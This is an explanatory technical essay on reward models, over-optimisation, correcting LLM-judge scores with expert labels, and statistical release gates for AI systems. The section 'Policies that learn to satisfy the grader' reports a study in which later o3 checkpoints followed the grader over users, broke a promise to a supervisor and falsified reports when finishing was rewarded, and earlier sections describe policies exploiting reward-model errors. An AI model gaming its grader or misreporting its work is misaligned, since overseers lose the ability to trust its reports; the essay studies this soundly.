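With a learning rate of 3, the first two factors multiply to 1. Reward model P therefore changes the three logits by +0.01, 0 and −0.01, which barely moves the probabilities. Reward model Q changes them by +0.5, −0.5 and 0. This raises the probability of the best answer from 33% to 51%, even though Q wrongly scores answer 3 above answer 2. Training with P would take about 30 steps to produce the same improvement.

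Multiplying all of P's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, but rescaling would not help in general, because a reward model may give nearly equal scores to the answers a policy usually writes and very different scores to other answers. Razin and colleagues put all the reward models in their experiments on the same scale, so scale alone does not explain the differences they found.

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves a minimum training time that grows as the variance of the reward shrinks. The minimum scales with the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes it ten times as long. The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. Training with the inaccurate one can still be fast if it scores one very good answer much higher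 than all the others.

The researchers tested this by training Pythia 2.8B, a small language model. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models, and made a sixth artificially by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of these six reward models and ArmoRM.

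| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True standard | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but scored them close together improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the less accurate models even worked better than the true standard.

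After one pass of training, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate but slow, so they do not mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

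Best-of-n doesn't have this problem. It picks the output with the highest score, however small the margin, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This may be one reason RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n results much better than training results.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which answers the policy writes, so a reward model can work well for training one policy and not another. Suppose a mathematics problem has two good solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry. One reward model gives 1 to the algebraic solution and 0 to everything else, and a second does the same for the geometric one. A policy that writes the algebraic solution 20% of the time and the geometric one 0.1% of the time has a reward variance of 0.16 under the first reward model and 0.001 under the second, so it would learn quickly from the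 first and hardly at all from the second. If those percentages were swapped, the policy would learn quickly only from the second.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their experiments with several Pythia and Llama models, the best of four public reward models depended on the policy being trained. High variance alone was not enough. One inaccurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own scores, but not in true quality.

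The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on the policy being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors as harmful, benign or beneficial. An error usually does little harm if the policy almost never writes the wrongly scored answer, or if the answer's score is below the policy's average reward, since training then makes that answer less likely anyway.

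More surprisingly, some reward errors help training. Suppose the best answer earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy writes the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's logit grows about 90 times as fast as the best one's. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time, and can keep doing so for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would prevent this.

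Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3 1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half marks for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could then work better. In some other cases, the model learned both instructions quickly with half marks and failed without them.

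### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that a policy's average reward keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. It happens because training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly only by mistake. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), using a second reward model as the measure of true quality. Many of the studies in this section do the same.

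For example, a policy might give three kinds of answer. Before training, 60% are unhelpful, 39.9% are good, and 0.1% are impressive but invented. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. In the policy that maximises average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, each answer's probability is its starting probability times e^(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller λ allows the policy to move further from its starting point.

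| λ | Average reward | Good answers | Invented answers | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 39.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 1/3 | 0.98 | 88.9% | 4.5% | 60% |
| 1/6 | 1.50 | 49.6% | 50.2% | 0.4% |
| 1/8 | 1.88 | 11.8% | 88.2% | 0.01% |

The last column shows the share of the policy's answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, counting only pairs in which one answer is truly better. The reward model stays fixed throughout training, so its accuracy falls sharply only because the policy's answers change. A test before training would include almost no invented answers, so the reward model would look nearly perfect. Moderate training helps, but further training does more harm than good, even though the average reward rises throughout.

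Wen and colleagues considered a milder case, in which each score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and quality and noise both follow bell curves. If quality has variance σ_q² and noise has variance σ_z², then a share σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_z²) of any gain in reward reflects a gain in true quality. When the two variances are equal, this share is half, and the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. Under these assumptions, quality grows more slowly than the reward but never falls.

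Wen and colleagues' best-of-n experiments did not always fit this model. As selection became stricter, quality hardly fell in one set of tests but clearly fell in another, even for reward models of similar accuracy. Random noise cannot explain the falls, so the reward models involved must also have made systematic mistakes about the highest-scoring answers, as in the invented example.

A reward model that does well at best-of-n can still be over-optimised in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a standard reward model and two variants did about equally well at best-of-n, but the policy quickly got worse when trained with PPO on either variant. Best-of-n can only pick from answers the original model writes, whereas repeated training can make very rare answers common.

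*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that explain their verdicts in words, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy was almost the same on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one of them). The researchers used each one to train Qwen3-8B under the same conditions. The average reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

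Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward models' explanations. A reward model might correctly prefer a comforting reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but its explanation might credit the reply's bulleted list. A model trained on its scores could then learn to write lists instead of showing empathy. Explanations were faulty for 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, and for 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

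Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policies at only 0.22 to 0.38. The share of verdicts with both the right answer and a sound explanation correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Most of this difference seems to come from the one reward model that failed. For the other six, the published averages give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide among the reward models that worked, but it did not identify the one that failed. The stricter measure has its own weakness, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether others matched them.

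A model can train on an evaluator's scores without over-optimising them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a 100-step run in which Qwen3-1.7B trained on a judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the model's true accuracy throughout, so the model never learned to get a higher average reward than its accuracy justified. The run was short and used questions with checkable answers, and with longer training the model might have learned to exploit errors in the judge's scores.

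### Policies that learn to satisfy the grader

A policy can earn high rewards by learning to do the task well or by learning to predict what the grader will reward. Both strategies produce the same outputs wherever the grader is right, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second strategy reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

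The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during a long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One version's documents said that the grader rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite, while the other's reversed these preferences. Any difference in how the two versions then wrote code showed whose preference they followed. The documents described both preferences because a model told only about the grader's might assume that users wanted the same thing.

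On average across 14 coding tests, later copies sided with the grader more strongly, whether its preference conflicted with what users wanted, what OpenAI's leadership wanted or what fictional European laws required. Preferences changed much less when the grader was not involved, so the later copies had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

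One experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 40% | 24% |
| Late copy | 87% | 9% |

In each case, OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference, according to the documents. So the late copy was more honest than the other copy when honesty appeared to be rewarded, and less honest when it did not. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

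The researchers checked the method by training three models that each favoured one known party. It identified the right party in most cases, although the model trained to favour users sometimes appeared to favour the grader. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points in a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. The difference was smaller for Kimi K2.5, with a shift of 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

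These results concern o3 without its safety training, and the invented documents may have differed in ways the researchers did not notice. But the results point to a risk that accuracy on fixed pairs cannot measure. A reward-seeking policy is more likely to exploit the grader mistakes it can predict than a policy that has learned to do the task.

### Testing on the policy's own answers

Defenders of accuracy can reply that most of these failures come from testing on the wrong pairs of answers. RewardBench's answers come from many models, while a reward model in training scores answers from only one policy. On this view, accuracy would be a good guide if the test used the policy's own answers to its training prompts.

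Some evidence supports this. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that did well on other models' answers but badly on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. Malik and colleagues found the largest drop in performance when the reward model and the policy came from different models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging how well answers suit individual users, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with training results than other benchmarks' scores do, which also suggests that a closer match helps.

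Other evidence is less favourable. Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's answers with ones written by the model they planned to train. The rank correlation between accuracy and the result of PPO rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and for best-of-n it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Shang and colleagues tested 13 reward models on four policies, using the training prompts to measure accuracy. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores an error if the wrongly preferred answer still scores below the policy's average. This usually predicted the results better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Their test is not decisive against the reply, because they matched the prompts but took the answer pairs from an existing dataset.

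If training changes the policy's answers, a useful test set also needs the kinds of answers the policy will write later, as well as those it writes at the start. In the invented example, the reward model was 99.8% accurate on pairs of answers from the starting policy, but 0.4% accurate on pairs from the policy after heavy training. Wen and colleagues found a related pattern when they varied the quality of the answers in the test pairs. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when each pair contained one of the best answers and a middling one. For best-of-n, which changes the output less, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better.

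Testing several answers to each prompt also helps. In Wen and colleagues' study, using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the best measure's correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to 0.69. Much of this advantage disappeared when they held the number of human comparisons constant.

Even a perfectly matched test of accuracy would not measure reward variance, since accuracy doesn't depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores. But a developer can measure the variance without human labels, by having the policy write several answers to each training prompt and checking how much their scores differ. Measuring accuracy requires new labels each time the policy changes. If experts compare 200 pairs of answers from each saved version of the policy, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a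 slow decline.

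## Correcting a system's average score with a small set of trusted labels

A developer can estimate a system's average quality with an evaluator that misjudges some outputs, as long as the developer knows how far off the evaluator's average is. The developer can estimate that error from a few hundred expert labels. The procedure has four steps, which the developer repeats for each system.

1. Run the evaluator on a large number of the system's outputs.
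2. Pick some further outputs at random, and have both the evaluator and experts judge them.
3. Subtract the expert label from the evaluator's score on each of these, and average the differences. The result estimates the evaluator's bias toward the system.
4. Subtract this bias from the evaluator's average on the large set.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. When used to estimate an average, the method is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. Let f be the evaluator's score, y the expert label, N the number of outputs in the large set, and n the number in the labelled set.

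Corrected average = (average of f over the N outputs) − (average of f − y over the n outputs)

Variance = (variance of f)/N + (variance of f − y)/n

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction. Because N is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term. The labels only have to measure the evaluator's errors, which vary less than the quality of the outputs if the evaluator is good.

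Suppose an evaluator passes 82% of 10,000 outputs. Experts label another 400 and find that 300 are good. The evaluator passes 290 of the good outputs and 30 of the bad ones, or 80% of the sample. Its estimated bias is therefore 80% − 75%, or 5 points, and the corrected average is 82% − 5 points, or 77%. Let f be the evaluator's verdict and y the experts' label, each 1 for good and 0 for bad. The variance of f is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.148. The evaluator is wrong on 40 of the 400 labeled outputs, so the variance of f − y is 0.10 − 0.05², or 0.0975. The standard error of the corrected average is √(0.148/10,000 + 0.0975/400), or 1.6 points.

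| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 82.0% | 81.2% to 82.8% |
| 400 labels alone | 75.0% | 70.8% to 79.2% |
| Corrected average | 77.0% | 73.8% to 80.2% |
| Weighted correction (explained below) | 76.5% | 73.5% to 79.5% |

The first interval is the narrowest but the least trustworthy, because it accounts for chance in which outputs were sampled but not for the evaluator's bias.

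Correcting each system's average score separately can also repair a ranking. In an earlier example, an evaluator that was right 95% of the time ranked system A below system B, although A was truly 4 points better. With enough evaluator scores, about 240 labels per system would make that gap two standard errors wide, compared with about 530 per system using labels alone.

### Giving a weak evaluator less weight

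This simple correction is worse than ignoring the evaluator when the evaluator is poor. The evaluator that was right on 70% of outputs scored system A 18 points too low. Its errors have a variance of 0.30 − 0.18², or about 0.27, while the true labels have a variance of 0.16, so measuring its bias would take more labels than measuring system A's quality directly to the same precision.

Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic dealt with this problem in *PPI++* (2023) by adding a weight, λ:

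Corrected average = (average of y) + λ × (evaluator's average on the large set − its average on the labelled set)

A λ of 1 gives the simple correction, and a λ of 0 uses the labels alone. The best λ is the covariance of f and y divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the variance of f. For the 400 labels above, it is 0.75, which gives an estimate of 75% + 0.75 × (82% − 80%), or 76.5%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 800 labels alone. For the 70% evaluator, the best λ is about 0.27, and it improves precision only as much as 12% more labels would.

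### Control variates

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had already proposed essentially the same estimator. They borrowed it from simulation, where researchers reduce noise by subtracting a related quantity with a known average, called a control variate. They also worked out how many times as many labels one would need without the metric:

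Gain = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human judgment, and γ is the variance of annotators' noise divided by the variance of true quality. When γ is 1, a metric with a correlation of 0.5 gives a gain of 1.14, and a perfect metric gives a gain of only 2, because estimating the overall level still requires noisy human ratings.

Chaganty and colleagues tested this by collecting 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions. The metrics of the time reduced costs by only 7% to 13%. Better questions for annotators helped somewhat. Having annotators correct a summary instead of rating its overall quality lowered γ from 1.00 to 0.36, but raised the cost of each judgment from about $0.15 to about $0.40.

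This formula uses the per-system correlation, which is calculated across a single system's outputs, so a metric can rank systems well yet save few labels. On the question-answering data, ROUGE-L agreed well with people about whole systems, but its correlation with their judgments across one system's answers was only 0.31. Conversely, an evaluator that only identifies which prompts a system handles badly can save labels, even if it cannot tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

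### Correcting with error rates

Yes-or-no labels allow another kind of correction. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, TPR the share of good outputs that the evaluator passes, and FPR the share of bad outputs that it passes. Then

Evaluator's average = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (evaluator's average − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The 70% evaluator passes 70% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and it gave system A an average of 62%. The formula corrects this to (0.62 − 0.30)/(0.70 − 0.30), or 80%, which is the true value.

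*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both rates. The method's main advantage is that the share of good outputs can differ between the labelled set and the test set. In a simulation where half of the test outputs were good, Lee and colleagues varied the share in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the prediction-powered estimate did not.

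Measuring the two rates once and reusing them for every new system fails if the evaluator's error rates differ between systems. Suppose an older system has 82% good outputs, and the evaluator passes 70% of its good outputs and 30% of its bad ones. A new system has only 80% good outputs, but its mistakes are subtler, so the evaluator passes 40% of its bad outputs and still passes 70% of its good ones. The raw averages are 62.8% for the old system and 64% for the new one. With the old rates, the formula gives 82% and 85%. The raw averages already ranked the worse system first, and the correction widens its lead from 1.2 points to 3 because it divides by TPR − FPR, here 0.4. The smaller this difference, known as Youden's J, the more the formula magnifies any mismatch in the rates.

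*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
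| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared rates made a wrong estimate much worse, and the interval still excluded zero. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size. An unlucky choice of labelled questions may explain the overstatement, since the method has almost no bias over repeated random choices.

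Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a good reason not to share rates, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Estimating J for each system also requires labels for each system, so the check needs many of the labels that sharing was meant to avoid.

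Even with the right rates, this correction is often less precise than just averaging the expert labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula, an evaluator that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right more than 85% of the time to be worth using, even in the most favourable case, when half of the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test for judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which prediction-powered estimates have a strictly smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen ones in large samples.

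### Judges with bounded error

With few labels, the estimated error rates can be far from the true ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by restricting the rates to a plausible range. The paper estimates how often a system fails, so here the TPR is the share of failures that the judge flags. It uses constrained maximum likelihood, which looks for the combination of failure rate, TPR and FPR that makes all the labels and verdicts most likely, while keeping TPR and FPR within 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled outputs. For example, if the judge flagged 18 of 20 labelled failures, the estimated TPR must lie between 78% and 94%.

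The restriction lowers variance but adds some bias. Shen and colleagues analyse this tradeoff in a simpler version of the method that fixes each rate at a single value. If that value is slightly wrong, the resulting bias remains however much data the developer collects. The method is therefore most useful with few labels, and unrestricted estimation eventually becomes more accurate as labels are added. When 10% of outputs are failures, an error in the FPR causes nine times as much bias as an equal error in the TPR.

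In tests on a classifier of toxic comments and on unsafe answers from Alpaca 7B, the full method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the improvement that 10% more labels would give. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. The first gain may be small partly because the ranges come from the same labels as the rest of the estimate, so they add no new information about the judge.

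### Why a judge may at best halve the labels

Could a cleverer correction save far more? Dorner and colleagues prove that it could not, as long as it is unbiased and uses randomly chosen yes-or-no labels and verdicts. With unlimited evaluator scores, the greatest possible gain is

Gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels across the system's outputs. PPI++ with the best λ reaches this limit. Their main theorem adds that if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true score, ρ² is at most one half. The judge is then worth at most a doubling of the labels, however many outputs it scores.

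To see why, suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 outputs are bad and the judge also makes at least 100 mistakes. If it catches 60 of the bad outputs, it misses 40, so at least 60 of its mistakes are false alarms. If it catches all 100, it raises at least 100 false alarms. Either way, at most half of its flags are right. When bad outputs are uncommon, ρ² is roughly the share of bad outputs caught times the share of flags that are right, so it cannot be much above one half. (The proof gives the exact limit.)

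| Bad outputs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Agreement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 1.2 |
| 10 (flags at random) | 90 | 82% | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 98% | 4.8 |

The judge in the third row agrees with experts on 82% of outputs and its average is exactly right, but using it saves no labels. The developer doesn't know that its bias is zero, and finding out would take as many labels as measuring the system directly. The judge in the last row makes far fewer mistakes than the system, so the limit of 2 does not apply to it.

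Dorner and colleagues calculated the greatest possible gain on real data. On MMLU, where the judge's own answers served as the answer key, the gain stayed below 2 except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2, even for some judges stronger than the model they judged. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged six models, the gain sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it.

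With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, using its probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain for every model. The gain slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is 5 points less accurate than the judge, but remained below 2 for Claude 3.5, which is more accurate than the judge. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on how a judge compares with the system it grades, so it still applies to newer judges when they grade systems at least as good as themselves.

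As mentioned earlier, the limit of 2 may not hold for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. It also doesn't apply directly to comparisons between evenly matched systems, where the true win rate is 50% and a judge may well agree with people 80% of the time. The correlation still limits the gain in these comparisons. If the judge's errors favour neither side, 80% agreement gives a ρ² of (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, and a gain of about 1.6.

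The proof doesn't cover biased methods, such as Shen and colleagues', or methods that choose which outputs to label. A developer could, for example, choose the outputs by dividing the prompts into groups and sampling each group separately. The correlation limit still applies within each group. In Dorner and colleagues' tests, a judge grading leading models rarely more than doubled the value of labels chosen this way.

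### Reusing one calibration for several systems

Landesberg and Narayan try to reduce the number of labels needed by sharing them between systems, and they check for when sharing fails. Their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, takes a sample of labelled outputs from a base system and fits a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected reference labels. The curve never falls as the score rises, and it can also account for answer length. The developer then applies the curve to other systems' scores.

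For each new system, the developer labels perhaps 50 to 200 outputs and calculates the average residual (the reference label minus the converted score). If this average differs significantly from zero, the calibration doesn't hold for that system, and the developer must recalibrate with labels from it or decline to report the system's average score.

The main test used the Chatbot Arena prompts and GPT-5 reference labels described earlier. Three of the four new systems passed. The fourth, which was instructed to be unhelpful, failed because its converted scores were 31 points too high on a 100-point scale. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini's scores for its own code also failed the check, with an average residual of −6.5 points.

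Calibration improved the accuracy of average scores much more than the ranking of systems. With the unhelpful system excluded, it reduced the typical error of an average from 8.3 points to about 2.3. Nominal 95% intervals from raw judge scores contained the true average in none of 50 runs. Calibrated intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained it only 15% to 52% of the time. Also correcting for the average residual and refitting the curve on resampled data raised this to about 95%. But raw scores already put 91% of pairs of systems in the right order, and calibration that also used answer length raised this only to 94%.

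Landesberg and Narayan also report ranking 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything, excluding the cost of the checks. This is consistent with the factor-of-two limit because the theorem compares methods at equal precision, and labelling all 5,000 answers from each system gives far more precision than is needed to rank five rather different systems. Sharing a calibration also assumes that the judge's errors are similar across systems, while the theorem covers methods that don't need this assumption.

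A system that passes the check may still have a biased average. If residuals have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 residuals has a margin of error of about 4 points. A bias of 2 points would therefore usually go unnoticed, yet it could reverse the order of two close systems. The average residual can also be zero because errors cancel, for instance if the calibrated scores are too high for long answers and too low for short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands of scores, which requires more labels. A developer should also repeat the check over time, because the relationship between scores and quality can change.

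The calibration can be biased when the mix of labels in the trusted set differs from that in the full data, a problem the Rogan-Gladen correction avoids. In a test on pairwise preferences, where people preferred the first answer about half the time, Landesberg and Narayan built labelled sets in which that share was 30% or 70%. The calibrated estimates were off by 14 points, while the Rogan-Gladen bias stayed below 1 point. Random sampling prevents this problem, but labels collected for another purpose may not be a random sample.

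### The individual verdicts stay the same

All of these methods correct the average but leave each verdict as unreliable as before. In the first example, the evaluator passed 8,200 of 10,000 outputs. Based on the labelled sample, about 770 of those are bad, and about 225 of the 1,800 it rejected are good. The developer has a good estimate of how many verdicts are wrong but still doesn't know which ones.

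The corrected average can be accurate even if the evaluator is useless. If a program passed or failed outputs by tossing a coin, every system would average about 50%, but with enough expert labels the correction would still recover each system's true average. The labels would supply all the information, and the best λ would be close to zero. A narrow confidence interval around a corrected average is therefore no evidence that the evaluator can judge individual outputs.

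## Deciding whether a system may be released

A release gate is a rule that allows or blocks a system's release based on measured results. The three main kinds each require something different from an evaluator.

| Gate | Example | What the evaluator has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the previous system | The new assistant gives dangerous advice no more often than the old one | The order of the two systems |
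| Failure rate below a limit | Fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 gives dangerous advice | The system's average |
| No case of a named severe failure | No test run ends with the agent deleting a customer's database | The verdict on each output |

A release gate that compares a new system with the previous one still works if the metric's errors affect both equally. But it doesn't protect users if the previous system was already too dangerous, and it can allow a slow decline. If the test can't detect increases of less than 10% in the failure rate, ten releases in a row could each fail almost 10% more often than the one before. The last would fail about 2.5 times as often as the system that preceded all ten.

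A fixed limit prevents that decline if the evaluator's average is accurate. But an accurate average is not enough for a named severe failure, because an evaluator that catches 90% of failures has a 10% chance of missing one that happens only once in a test.

Developers' policies leave the criteria for release fairly open. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as ways to keep risks at an "acceptable level". Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, so someone still has to decide what evidence is enough. OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*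 (2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release.

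### A limit of one failure in a thousand

Suppose a company will release a system only if fewer than 0.1% of its outputs are harmful. Its evaluator catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the true failure rate is θ,

Flag rate = 0.90 × θ + 0.01 × (1 − θ)

The table shows what to expect in 100,000 outputs.

| True failure rate | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Flag rate |
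|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 45 | 1,000 | 1.04% |
| 0.10% | 90 | 999 | 1.09% |
| 0.20% | 180 | 998 | 1.18% |

The evaluator ranks the systems correctly, but its flag rates are useless as estimates of the failure rate. If read as failure rates, they put every system at more than ten times the limit. Even a system that never failed would have a flag rate of 1%.

The ranking is also fragile, because the best and worst systems in the table differ by only 0.13 points. By the earlier rule of two standard errors, detecting that gap takes about 49,000 outputs per system, compared with about 4,400 if every label were correct. More outputs don't help if the false positive rate differs between the systems. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 1.14% of the safer system's harmless outputs and 1% of the other's, the safer system would look worse. This could easily happen if, for example, the safer system more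 often explained why a request was dangerous and the evaluator mistook the explanation for harmful advice.

The company could subtract the expected false alarms, using the correction for known error rates described earlier. The estimated failure rate is then (flag rate − 1%)/0.89, which converts the 1.04% flag rate back to a failure rate of 0.05%. But a small error in the assumed 1% false positive rate can reverse the decision.

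| True failure rate | Actual false positive rate | Flag rate | Estimated failure rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.1% | 1.14% | 0.16% | Wrongly blocked |
| 0.20% | 0.9% | 1.08% | 0.09% | Wrongly released |

Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.05 points would take about 150,000 expert labels on harmless outputs. If experts labelled only 400 and the evaluator had flagged four of them, the true rate could be between about 0.3% and 2.5%.

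Experts can save a lot of time by checking only the flagged outputs. For the system with a 0.05% failure rate, they would check about 1,045 of the 100,000 outputs and confirm 45 failures. Dividing 45 by the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 50 failures, or 0.05%. False alarms still take time to check, but they no longer distort the estimate because the experts exclude them.

The estimate still depends on the catch rate. If the evaluator really caught only 40% of failures, the same 45 confirmed cases would mean a failure rate of about 0.11%, over the limit. Catch rates are hard to measure when failures are rare, since 100,000 random outputs from a system at the limit contain only about 100 failures.

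### When a test finds no failures

Developers often report that a test found no failures. If a system fails at rate p, the chance that n independent outputs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) and drops to 5% when np is about 3. A test of n outputs with no failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs 3,000 outputs without a failure.

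Missed failures weaken this result. If the evaluator catches a share s of failures, the test only shows that the rate of catchable failures is below 3/n, so the true rate may be as high as 3/(s × n).

Repeated runs of the same prompt weaken it too, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If each prompt has m runs and the outcomes of any two runs of one prompt have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth roughly

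n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. The table applies both corrections to tests with 3,000 runs and no confirmed failures.

| Test | Share of failures caught | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 different prompts | 100% | 0.10% |
| 3,000 different prompts | 90% | 0.11% |
| 3,000 different prompts | 50% | 0.20% |
| 60 prompts, 50 runs each, ρ = 0.1 | 100% | 0.6% |
| 60 prompts, 50 runs each, ρ = 1 | 100% | 5% |

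In the last row, every run of a prompt ends the same way, so the test contains only 60 separate pieces of evidence.

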